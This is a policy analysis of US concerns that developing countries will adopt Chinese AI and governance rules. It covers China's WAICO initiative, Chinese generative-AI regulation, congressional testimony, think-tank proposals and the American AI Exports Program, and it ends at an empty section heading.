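# US Fears of Losing Influence over AI Rules in Developing Countries to China

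## What are China and the United States offering developing countries on AI rules?

Many US officials, legislators and policy analysts fear that developing countries are adopting Chinese AI and, with it, Chinese ideas about how governments should control the technology. They argue this would give China more say than the United States over the laws and technical standards that apply in much of the world.

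The US fear combines three claims: that developing countries use Chinese AI, that using it makes them dependent on China, and that they adopt Chinese rules. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a ministry can run a Chinese model on its own computers and still copy the European Union's AI law.

The Global South is a political label, with no fixed membership, for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. AI governance means the laws, technical standards, international agreements and informal norms that decide how people may build and use AI. The AI stack is the set of layers an AI service needs: chips and data centers, data, models, security and applications. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and adapt it. Many leading Chinese developers publish theirs, while the strongest US models are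 mostly closed, so China can offer developing countries models that cost them very little.

### Why both powers want these countries on their side

The simplest reason to court developing countries is their votes in the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote and developing countries hold a large majority. The Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding, but they set the vocabulary and create new bodies, and later negotiators tend to start from them.

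Standards also matter commercially, because a company whose products already fit an agreed technical standard doesn't have to redesign them, while its rivals do. *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, a survey from the Indian defense institute IDSA, argues that Beijing expects this advantage for Chinese firms. It also says that whoever builds the first institution for international rule-making gets to shape the definitions that others must then argue over. Developing countries are also a market for chips and cloud services now, and for applications later.

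Developing countries worry about being left behind. IDSA cites a 2018 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that leading AI countries could gain 20 to 25 percent in net economic benefits, compared with 5 to 15 percent for developing economies. The estimate's numbers are too old to rely on, but China has built its offers around the gap it describes.

### China's proposals from 2023 to 2026

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a summit of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of overseas infrastructure. That program includes the Digital Silk Road, which covers telecom networks, cables, data centers and, increasingly, AI. The AI initiative is a short list of principles: every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system; suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to; and governments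 should not form exclusive blocs or use AI to interfere in each other's affairs. China also called for risk-based testing and assessment of AI, more representation for developing countries, and UN talks on an international body for AI.

In 2024 China moved from stating principles to offering practical help. In July the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use AI themselves. The United States supported it. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, points out that the resolution tied AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. China then set up a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which it chairs with Zambia. The group brings together some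 eighty countries and UN entities for seminars and other events.

The AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All followed in September 2024 and covers digital infrastructure, uses of AI in industry, training, data and safety. In October 2026 China released a progress report on the plan. China's Foreign Ministry said in its *Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026* that the report treats access to technology as the starting point and independent development as the goal, and favors open-source models and projects based on what recipients want.

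Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. Its thirteen points cover cooperation on safety, infrastructure such as computing power and data centers, data standards, and sustainable development. China also calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance in the plan. Li also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), though Basu notes that the proposal had few administrative details at the time.

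A year later Xi attended the Shanghai conference in person. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes his speech, which presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. According to IDSA, China offered 5,000 training places there, as well as joint centers for applying AI with regional groupings that include the African Union, the League of Arab States, the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN and the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States. The conference also produced two documents, one on AI cooperation and development and the other on AI ethics, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

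### What WAICO is, and what it can do

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on July 16, 2026. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia were among the first signatories. So were Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states. At least seven more countries signed on July 31; Fudan University (2026) names Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania.

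On November 6, China's legislature ratified the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the organization had 38 founding members and that China was taking the lead in ratifying the agreement (*Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*). IDSA counts 39 members, but the official figure is 38. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to Kazakov's report for the Russian broadcaster Vesti, *Agreement on Creating the World AI Cooperation Organization Accepted* (2026).

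WAICO has a treaty, a seat and a list of members, but on November 9 Guo was still talking about getting it "up and running". Its 38 members are about a fifth of the UN's membership and less than half the number in the Group of Friends, where joining commits a government to very little. No Western power has signed. Even so, enough countries have joined to make Basu's May 2026 judgment that developing countries had not backed Beijing's proposed institutions out of date. The members include Indonesia and Vietnam, which are both significant countries and not Chinese clients.

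The fullest official account of the powers of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is Sun and Zhou (2026), *The World AI Cooperation Organization Will Focus on Three Areas of Work*, a Chinese-language report for the state news agency Xinhua. The first area is capacity-building through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encouraging shared open-source projects. The third is supporting the UN's role, including the Global Digital Compact, its 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Sun and Zhou describe WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation. They write that joining does not affect a member's dealings with third parties and places no "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development.

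That describes a forum and a broker, with no stated power to inspect members, punish them or write binding law, though the word "unnecessary" leaves some room. WAICO's work on technical standards is probably the function to watch. The RCC lists harmonizing those standards and making systems work together among WAICO's main tasks, and even voluntary standards can be hard to avoid once ministries write them into their purchasing rules.

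### China's rules at home

China does not ask other countries to copy its AI law in any of these documents, and that law is much stricter than its diplomatic proposals. The central text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, and three of their requirements matter most here.

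China requires a provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilize people to file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and to pass a security assessment. In practice, officials test a chatbot before its public launch, so the procedure works much like a license. Providers must also uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites subversion of state power or damages national unity. Under a 2024 technical document, a company keeps a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those that testers sample from it.

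Other parts of China's regime resemble European rules. Companies must respect personal data and intellectual property in training, act against discrimination, and label AI-generated content. A foreign government that adopts a labeling rule therefore may not have taken it from China. Adopting registration together with political content control would be much stronger evidence of Chinese influence.

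The Measures do not apply to services that a company offers only abroad. Kenya or Peru would have a Chinese-style registration system only if its own legislators enacted one. Content limits can spread without a change in local law, because developers train some refusals into the model itself, and anyone who downloads the weights gets those refusals too, at least until someone retrains it. Basu writes that a Chinese company's model "might" censor material on topics such as the right to protest wherever it runs.

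Internationally, China mostly asks for sovereignty, development and a central role for the UN. Some of its requests overlap with its domestic concerns. IDSA finds that Chinese diplomats press for technical standards, ways of assessing risk, and rules on cross-border data flows and on privacy in AI training. But a government can agree to all of these without reviewing chatbots for political content.

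### Two readings of China's motives

The Chinese government explains its offer in terms of fairness. Guo said in October 2026 that global governance could not become more just unless the Global South became more capable, and that every country has a right to the basic means of developing AI independently, along a path that suits its own conditions. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) similarly described WAICO as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave this account some support at the Shanghai conference, where he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI.

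Basu sees the same record as an attempt to make the world's AI norms resemble those of the Chinese Communist Party. On this view, respect for digital sovereignty means in practice that outsiders may not object when a state censors or surveils its citizens. Basu expects China to use WAICO to agree on positions with friendly governments, then promote them in the UN as a bloc. IDSA puts more weight on material interests. Cooperation gives Chinese developers varied data and a place to test their AI in the Global South, which helps them make up for US export controls, which require a license to send advanced chips and certain other technology abroad. IDSA also thinks WAICO could grow into a rival regime with its own norms.

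These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. China can want poorer countries to have AI and also want them to get it from Huawei. WAICO has not yet done anything that can be judged, so the critics base their case on norms largely on inferences from how China governs at home and from its earlier diplomacy over the internet. But the sovereignty principle protects a government that censors as much as one that wants to write a strict privacy law, and Chinese officials have shown no wish to distinguish between the two.

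### The US position

In March 2024 the United States sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, asked governments to respect human rights when using them, and urged help for developing countries. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. That July, the United States joined the consensus on China's own AI resolution.

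The Trump administration dropped this approach. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the priority was winning the AI race. The AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy, came out that July, three days before Li Qiang's speech in Shanghai. In a passage headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the administration complains that too many international bodies have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It instructs the State and Commerce Departments to push for innovation and American values, and against authoritarian influence, in diplomatic and standards bodies. Basu says that the plan offers only opposition to China and no diplomatic agenda of its own. That is slightly too harsh, since favoring light rules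 is an agenda, but it offers little to a government that wants help writing an AI law.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), adopted without a vote in August 2025, set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue in which governments would discuss AI governance. The next month Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2; only the United States and Paraguay voted against. A US diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), issued in July, presents itself as a balanced assessment of evidence on AI's benefits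 and risks.

Those 117 votes show how few governments share the US objection to any UN role. They don't amount to support for China, because US allies in Europe and Asia cast some of them and the panel of scientists is not a Chinese project.

Washington has also left some of the forums where it used to argue for its approach. Basu reports that the United States cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy staff and budget. At the start of 2026, according to Basu, it also withdrew from the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cyber skills. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan described the US aim: "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack." The Commerce Department's exports program is meant to achieve this.

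Trump told foreign leaders on November 19, 2026, that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. China had ratified the WAICO agreement less than two weeks earlier.

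## What do officials, Congress and think tanks in Washington fear?

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) gives the most complete version of the US fear. Wong and Fedasiuk are fellows at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and Fedasiuk used to advise the State Department on China. Their argument, combined with statements by members of Congress and their witnesses, is that developing countries adopt Chinese AI because it is cheap, and switching to another supplier then becomes costly. In this account, Chinese technical standards take hold, Chinese norms on censorship and surveillance follow, and these governments eventually side with Beijing in international bodies.

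### A hypothetical health ministry

A health ministry in a lower-income country might want software to summarize patient records and answer nurses' questions. It could download a Chinese open-weight model for free and run it on Huawei's cloud if that offered the lowest price. So far, this scenario requires only that the model is good enough and that no US company makes a comparable offer.

Two years later the ministry keeps its records on Huawei's servers, its programmers have written their software around Huawei's tools, and the contract has years to run. Engineers could replace the model fairly easily by loading another one, then adapting and testing it. Moving the records and rewriting the software would cost much more. The claim about switching costs therefore depends on the ministry not having prepared for a move, for example by requiring common data formats.

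The ministry then invites bids for a larger system. Huawei's consultants help write the specifications, which call for Chinese data formats and safety tests, so a US bidder would have to redesign its product. This step holds only if officials accept the supplier's suggestions when they could use an international standard, and if the two differ enough to matter.

It is harder to see how the health contract would spread censorship and surveillance. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek refuse to discuss the events of June 4, 1989, in Tiananmen Square, as Wong and Fedasiuk point out, but nurses are unlikely to ask about them. For Chinese norms to spread, the interior ministry or the legislature would have to decide to license chatbots or track citizens, and neither had any part in the health contract. The argument holds only if Chinese technology would prompt them to do something they would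 not have done anyway.

Finally, the country votes with China at the UN. This assumes its diplomats care about the health ministry's cloud contract, either because China threatens to cut off the service or because they fear it might. The friendship with Beijing could also come before the contract, since a government already friendly to Beijing is more likely to buy from Huawei.

A long sequence of events can be unlikely even if each step is likely. If each of the four steps after the purchase had a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the purchase would lead to a vote for China only about 24 percent of the time. The 70 percent figure is invented, and the last two steps are probably less likely than that.

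### How Chinese rules could spread

Rules can also spread without a purchase, so this arithmetic weakens the case for the fear less than it seems to. Wong and Fedasiuk describe three routes. One is through international standards bodies, to which China submitted 505 proposals in 2025, by its government's count. They concede that analysts disagree about whether such numbers reflect technical strength or just a push for volume.

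Regional agreements could also give China influence over AI rules. In September 2025 China and ASEAN agreed to set up an AI safety network and remove barriers to data flows between them. But Wong and Fedasiuk worry most that governments will adopt Chinese rules along with Chinese infrastructure. They argue that a government may copy Chinese regulations out of convenience when Chinese consultants already advise its ministry and Huawei equipped its data center.

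They fear in particular that other countries will copy TC260-003, the 2024 Chinese technical document that also sets the refusal test for chatbots. It tells developers to sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 percent contain "illegal and negative" information. A US company facing such a rule abroad could build a separate model for that country, leave the market, or comply and accept the damage to its reputation. Google faced a similar choice in China, where it censored its search results from 2006 and withdrew in 2010.

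Wong and Fedasiuk say Chinese companies would already comply. That is plausible for procedures such as data audits and labels, but less so for content, because governments want to suppress different things. A model that avoids the subjects Beijing forbids would not automatically satisfy a censor in Riyadh or Hanoi.

Much of their case also concerns what would happen if more countries adopted such rules. Their closest examples are joint AI standards that China has announced with Laos and Cambodia, and efforts to translate Chinese technical standards for use as a reference in ASEAN. Neither is a law, though both could influence later laws.

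### The Huawei precedent

Many people in Washington find the chain plausible because they think they have already seen its first half happen in telecoms. Microsoft's president gave the standard account to the Senate in May 2025, in *Winning the AI Race* (Smith, 2025). He said American and European companies such as Lucent, Ericsson and Nokia built the products that first defined telecom standards. Huawei then invested in its own technology while the Chinese government subsidized its sales, especially in the developing world, and its equipment became the backbone of many national networks. Washington treated this as a security problem only after the equipment was in place.

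*Countering the Digital Silk Road* (Chilukuri and Scanlon, 2025) concludes from Huawei's success that market forces alone will not get other countries to buy from the United States and its allies. According to the report, Huawei now operates in more than 170 countries and is the world's largest supplier of telecom equipment. Chilukuri and Scanlon wrote the report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, with funding from the Smith Richardson Foundation.

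In June 2026 Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official who now works for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told a CNAS panel that China can supply open-weight models, and often the infrastructure under them, free or at a much lower price. According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, she warned of a "Huawei model on steroids", in which countries in the Global South rely on Chinese infrastructure that does not work with American systems.

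The comparison holds for price and partly for financing. Smith reported that China was starting to offer developing countries subsidized access to scarce chips and promising to build data centers. Wong and Fedasiuk put Chinese investments and contracts under the Digital Silk Road at more than $22 billion across 106 countries since 2017. A finance ministry short of cash may reasonably choose a worse system because it comes with a loan.

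The comparison with Huawei fails on how hard the technology is to replace. An operator has to replace physical equipment across the country to get rid of a Huawei phone network, but the imaginary health ministry could change its open-weight model without touching any hardware. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee that developers can run Chinese open models on computers of their own choosing. In that case the Chinese developer can't switch the model off, raise its price or read what users type. The danger of dependence is mostly in cloud services, where Weinstein's warning is also strongest.

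Chilukuri and Scanlon worry that foreign sales pay for Chinese research. Huawei earned nearly $50 billion abroad in 2024, 41 percent of its revenue, and spent $25 billion on research and development. Free model downloads, however, bring in no direct revenue, and Chan notes that US companies earn far more from their closed models.

China is also short of advanced AI chips, the main thing it would need to export. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. US companies also hold about 70 percent of the world cloud market by Chilukuri and Scanlon's count, a much better starting position than they had in telecoms. China can give away its models to any number of countries, but it will struggle to supply enough chips for data centers across the developing world.

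### What witnesses told Congress

Most congressional testimony about AI and China concerns the chips China can buy or the technology it can steal. Witnesses discuss developing countries much less often, and they hardly ever mention those countries' AI laws.

Worldwide adoption of AI got the most attention at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, 2025. Brad Smith of Microsoft said the race would depend above all on whose technology was "most broadly adopted in the rest of the world" (Lima-Strong, 2025), and that whoever got there first would be difficult to supplant (Axios, 2025). Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, told senators that countries unable to get US technology would choose what was available. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned of "another Huawei" and called for a "tech NATO" of five democracies that would tell other countries which suppliers to trust.

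The speakers spoke mainly about markets and security. At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, attacked European regulation. Many in Washington also dislike European rules, which are the main alternative to Chinese ones.

Chhabra (2025), head of national security at the AI company Anthropic, testified on the company's behalf before the Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on East Asia on December 2, 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he described global adoption as a contest separate from the race to build the best models. He argued that the country whose AI infrastructure spreads most widely will have great influence over whether AI advances democratic or authoritarian values. He proposed that the United States and its allies agree on voluntary standards for trusted AI, modeled on the first Trump administration's campaign for telecom networks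 free of Chinese suppliers. But he called chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor that Washington could control.

The subcommittee's leaders also connected technology with values. Its Republican chairman, Pete Ricketts, said that China would reshape the global system with "authoritarian values", MeriTalk reported. The senior Democrat, Chris Coons, wanted other countries to build on American chips, clouds and models, and "as a consequence" on American values, according to *REMARKS*, published by his office. Neither explained how a chip or a cloud contract would change a government's values, which is the hardest part of the argument.

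The other witnesses that day focused on China's capabilities. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen argued for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Miller (2025) compared the two countries' computing power, talent and electricity. Mulvenon (2025) discussed the Chinese military's use of AI and what it meant for chip controls.

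On January 14, 2026, a witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The testimony, published as *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), was almost entirely about chips and did not mention developing countries or their AI rules. The witness opposed selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, partly because they would help subsidized Chinese companies take market share from US developers and cloud providers.

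The FDD testimony rejects the idea that China would become "addicted" to American chips if it could buy enough of them, arguing that Beijing would use them to catch up and then replace its supplier. If so, buying a foreign technology does not always make the buyer dependent on it. China can avoid dependence because its government has put an estimated $145 billion into its chip industry since 2014. Kenya or Laos could not do the same to replace foreign data centers, but they don't need to build substitutes for open-weight models because other developers already have.

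On April 16, 2026, the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing about technology theft. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, described espionage, sabotage and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He did not discuss what developing countries buy or which rules they adopt. Chan said at the same hearing that Chinese cloud companies were expanding in emerging markets and that developers from Japan to Africa were building on Chinese models, but he did not claim that Chinese law was spreading with them. He suggested that the government give US companies incentives to release open models.

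Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on June 11, 2026, almost entirely about export controls. He also asked, in a sentence or two each, whether China would build AI into authoritarian government and then export those systems, and warned that selling chips to China would help it supply AI infrastructure to third countries.

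Smith, Chhabra, Chan and Feith all offer some support for the idea that Chinese AI could spread, but none names a developing country that has copied a Chinese AI law. The worry about votes in international bodies is older than the one about AI. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Malign Influence of the People's Republic of China* (2025), Senator Jim Risch accused China at a January 2025 hearing of co-opting the UN to avoid scrutiny of its human rights record, a complaint that does not depend on who supplies a country's AI.

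### What the think tanks recommend

Chilukuri and Scanlon worry about lost sales, spying and sabotage, extra income for China's technology industry, and the spread of tools for authoritarian rule. They studied Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia and interviewed officials and companies there. Their evidence of spying includes the African Union's headquarters, which Chinese firms built and equipped. They write that in 2018 staff found the building had sent data to Shanghai every night for more than five years.

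As evidence on authoritarian rule, Chilukuri and Scanlon count at least 80 countries with Chinese surveillance technology and describe a database that the Chinese company ZTE helped build in Venezuela, which records citizens' welfare benefits, social media use and voting history. This is much better evidence for the fear than a chatbot that avoids a few topics. But it shows a government buying a tool it wanted, and Chilukuri and Scanlon accept that the political effect depends on how each government uses and regulates the technology.

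Warnings about the security of Chinese technology have often failed to persuade buyers. "We don't care about being listened to by the Chinese," some officials told Chilukuri and Scanlon, who add that Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying had damaged US credibility. They therefore advise Washington to compete in a few important countries and sectors instead of trying to block Chinese technology everywhere. They would quadruple the lending limit of the US International Development Finance Corporation, a government lender, to $240 billion and train foreign officials to count security and maintenance when they compare prices.

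Under another of their proposals, countries that wanted a special technology partnership with the United States might have to give up their China-linked digital infrastructure. This would be harder for countries to accept, because one whose phone network runs on Huawei equipment could lose more than it gained from the partnership.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, puts more weight on what developing countries want. Unger and McLean wrote its paper *An Open Door* with funding from Meta, soon after the AI Action Plan of July 2025. They argue that open models let countries adapt AI to their own languages and needs without tying themselves to one supplier. They call the plan's export package a step in the right direction but say it has no "developing country angle", because it ignores the laws, skills and institutions countries need before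 they can use the technology. They also want the government to restore the expertise it lost when it dismantled its aid agency, USAID.

CSIS sees open models as a way out of dependence, while Wong and Fedasiuk see Chinese ones as a way for Beijing's political preferences to spread. Both can be right, since a ministry may be free to change its model at any time and still get a Chinese model's refusals until it does. But CSIS's advice to use open models has become more awkward for Washington, because a country that follows it today may well choose a Chinese one. CSIS's main example of an open model was Meta's Llama, and by April 2026 Chan was telling Congress that Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken it.

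Wong and Fedasiuk disagree most clearly with the administration about international bodies. They say it treats these bodies as an obstacle when it should be competing for influence in them, and that its absence leaves other countries to choose between Chinese and European rules. CSIS also wants the United States to take part in multilateral forums. Chhabra and Cantwell would start with a smaller group of allies, an approach that Wong and Fedasiuk consider too narrow on its own. Wong and Fedasiuk admit that their own plan has a gap, because Washington has not agreed on what it wants other countries to do with AI. Without that agreement, American diplomats could return to every standards body and still have little to propose.

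Several critics think the administration is also weakening its own offer. Chilukuri and Scanlon say that Washington can't ask countries to limit China's leverage over them while using sudden changes in tariffs and export controls as leverage itself. In June 2026 the government placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Axios reported that Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, expected such decisions to push much of the world toward Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin. That same week Jacob Helberg, the State Department's top economic official, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", while China tells developing countries that sovereignty is their right.

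### Who gains from talk of a race

Companies and contractors can profit from talk of a race with China, which may bring them government contracts, help with exports and lighter regulation. Dawn's *AI giants give Congress policy wishlist for beating China* (2025) reported after the May hearing that the US technology industry had seized on DeepSeek's success to press for policies it favored.

The companies' interests are easy to see in the testimony. Smith asked the government to drop limits on how many advanced chips companies could ship to many countries when Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than forty. Chhabra said his framework for trusted AI would naturally lead allies to prefer transparent American models, which Anthropic sells. Meta paid for a CSIS paper that recommends open models, Meta's specialty at the time, and praises an alliance that Meta helped found. Smith also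 sits on CSIS's board, according to its *The Golden Opportunity for American AI featuring Brad Smith* (2025).

Companies with a commercial interest in AI policy can still be right about the spread of Chinese AI. Chilukuri and Scanlon, funded by a private foundation, give much the same account of Huawei as Microsoft, and anyone can check it against Huawei's sales. The companies' interests are clearer in the policies they propose. Microsoft wanted to export more chips, Anthropic wanted stricter controls on chips for China, and the paper that Meta funded called for more open models. Legislators have good reason to be more suspicious of these proposals than of the shared warning that Chinese AI is spreading.

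Commercial interest also does little to explain the claim that Chinese rules will follow Chinese technology. The companies barely made that claim to Congress, and it comes mainly from an essay by Wong and Fedasiuk that lists no sponsor. The claim needs better evidence regardless of who makes it.

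## How does the US program to export American AI work, and what do its critics say?

The Trump administration's main answer to Chinese AI abroad is to help American companies sell theirs. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that if the United States doesn't meet foreign demand for AI, other countries will turn to its rivals and come to depend on them. The administration therefore wants to export the whole American AI stack, including its standards, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance".

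President Trump turned this into a program the same day, July 23, 2025, with Executive Order 14320. Beyond promoting sales, the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), commits the United States to ensuring that American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". It also makes the secretary of state responsible for helping partner countries develop "pro-innovation" regulation. Washington thus hopes that countries that adopt its technology will also adopt its rules, much the same effect it fears from China, though it has lighter rules in mind.

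### From the order to 33 packages

In October 2025 the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration asked companies and the public 28 questions about how the exports program should work. They included which countries the program should prioritize and whether it should promote American technical standards. The Federal Register (2025) lists 238 comments in reply.

The call for proposals opened on April 1, 2026, after a rollout that Axios described as delayed and "sometimes marred by confusion" in *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026). It closed on June 30 with 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Berlin think tank GPPi, in *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), notes that officials said the number of applications exceeded expectations,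 while former Commerce officials told Politico they had expected far more.

Under Commerce's timetable, a complete proposal submitted on the last day should have received an answer by about September 20. Commerce named the first 33 packages eight weeks later, on November 16. By then it had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, because a newer executive order directs officials to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that a second phase opened on November 30, letting companies seek support for a single deal without offering the full stack.

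### What a package must contain

Under the program, a group of companies, or consortium, puts together a full-stack AI package in advance, and American officials then offer it to foreign governments and businesses. When it applies, the consortium must name a target market but doesn't need a buyer.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each package to cover all five layers of the AI stack, though the buyer can choose to buy only some of them. Each consortium is led by one American company, which can't be a subsidiary of a foreign company.

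Under the US-content rule, the Commerce Department presumes that a package is American enough if US manufacturing accounts for at least 51 percent of its hardware's value, but it can approve packages that fall short. A strict rule would have been awkward because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design.

Americans must generally own and control at least 51 percent of the company that holds a model's intellectual property. A consortium can also offer a foreign open-weight model if a qualifying American company adapts, secures and supports it, but the program excludes all Chinese open-weight models.

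Foreign companies can join a consortium. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can be the main hardware supplier or provide the models, as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for its home country. GPPi gives the example of the French developer Mistral in a package for France. An Indian developer could presumably do the same in India, but the option is of little use to a country with no AI developer of its own.

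Chinese-owned companies may not be members, subcontractors or local partners. This rule covers only a company's ownership, so an African telecom operator with a Huawei network could still be a local partner. That makes the program more practical than some proposals in Washington that would have countries remove their Chinese equipment first.

Salesforce, a US business software company, built its package largely from its existing products. Stan reports that the infrastructure layer is Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud architecture, running on US infrastructure. Informatica, its data-management business, covers the data layer. The models are Salesforce's own xGen family and some from other companies. Customers use them through Agentforce, a platform for AI agents that effectively serves as the application layer. Stan names no separate security product. A health ministry that bought this package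 would rent software for tasks such as answering patients' questions, but wouldn't get its own data center.

### How Commerce chooses, and what the companies get

The commerce secretary approves any proposal he finds to be in the national interest, after consulting the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. Commerce doesn't score proposals or limit how many it accepts. Under the International Trade Administration's notice, the secretary considers whether a proposal follows the program's rules, advances the executive order's goals and protects national security. He also considers its cybersecurity, including whether it fits American standards such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Those are the only American rules that the selection criteria promote by name. A company gets no credit under the criteria for helping a foreign government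 write an AI law.

Companies in an approved package can get introductions to foreign officials, a place at government events, faster reviews of export licenses and referrals to government lenders. They receive at least one of these benefits when officials think it serves the US interest. But the Commerce Department doesn't promise that they will get a license or loan, or that American diplomats will argue for the package in any particular negotiation.

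The financing benefit matters most for poor countries, but it is a referral, which helps much less than a loan. Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, explained in *The Hard Part Won't Be Exporting US AI* (August 2025) that China's policy banks lend a government the money for an entire project, and the government then pays a Chinese company to build it. American agencies mostly offer guarantees, insurance or part of the financing, so the company still bears much of the risk. At Konza Technopolis, a planned smart city in Kenya, Chinese loans paid for the project, and Huawei built a national data center and trained local workers to run it.

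In *The Other AI Race*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) found that the US Export-Import Bank had money for competing with China but spent little of it on AI. From 2020 to 2023, 88 percent of the support from its program for this purpose went to renewable energy and wireless communications. The other eight sectors, including AI, shared the rest. Lu and Winter-Levy want the bank to offer cheaper loans for data centers, accept more defaults, and loosen its 51 percent US-content rule, which exporters say is hard to meet when parts come from many countries.

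### Which countries are buying?

Because a package does not need a buyer, 33 is the number of offers, not sales. It does not show how many lower-income countries will end up with American AI.

The deals identified so far are with richer countries. The earliest one promoted under the program's name is a South Korean AI data center, according to Winter-Levy and Tawil in Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026). On November 23, 2026, a week after naming the packages, Commerce agreed to authorize exports to Qatar of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, about one for every ten people in the country. Up to 200,000 are for data centers that US companies operate there and up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

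The Qatar agreement is a direct deal between governments, and Commerce's announcement doesn't mention the exports program. It resembles earlier deals in the Gulf, where buyers could pay for the chips themselves and mainly needed permission to import them. A poor country, by contrast, may face no special restrictions on chips but be unable to pay for a data center. By early December the packages had been on offer for less than three weeks, so the lack of an identifiable sale to a lower-income country proves little yet.

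Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, planned a data center in Kenya that would use one gigawatt of power, in a country with only a few gigawatts of generating capacity. The project has reportedly stalled, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which advises offering smaller projects that match what customers will use.

In February 2026 the administration also announced the Tech Corps, a Peace Corps program that would send volunteers with technical skills to help partner countries use American AI. This addresses the skills shortage that CSIS complained about, but volunteers can't replace the lending and staff that a large public project needs.

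### Would companies make these deals anyway?

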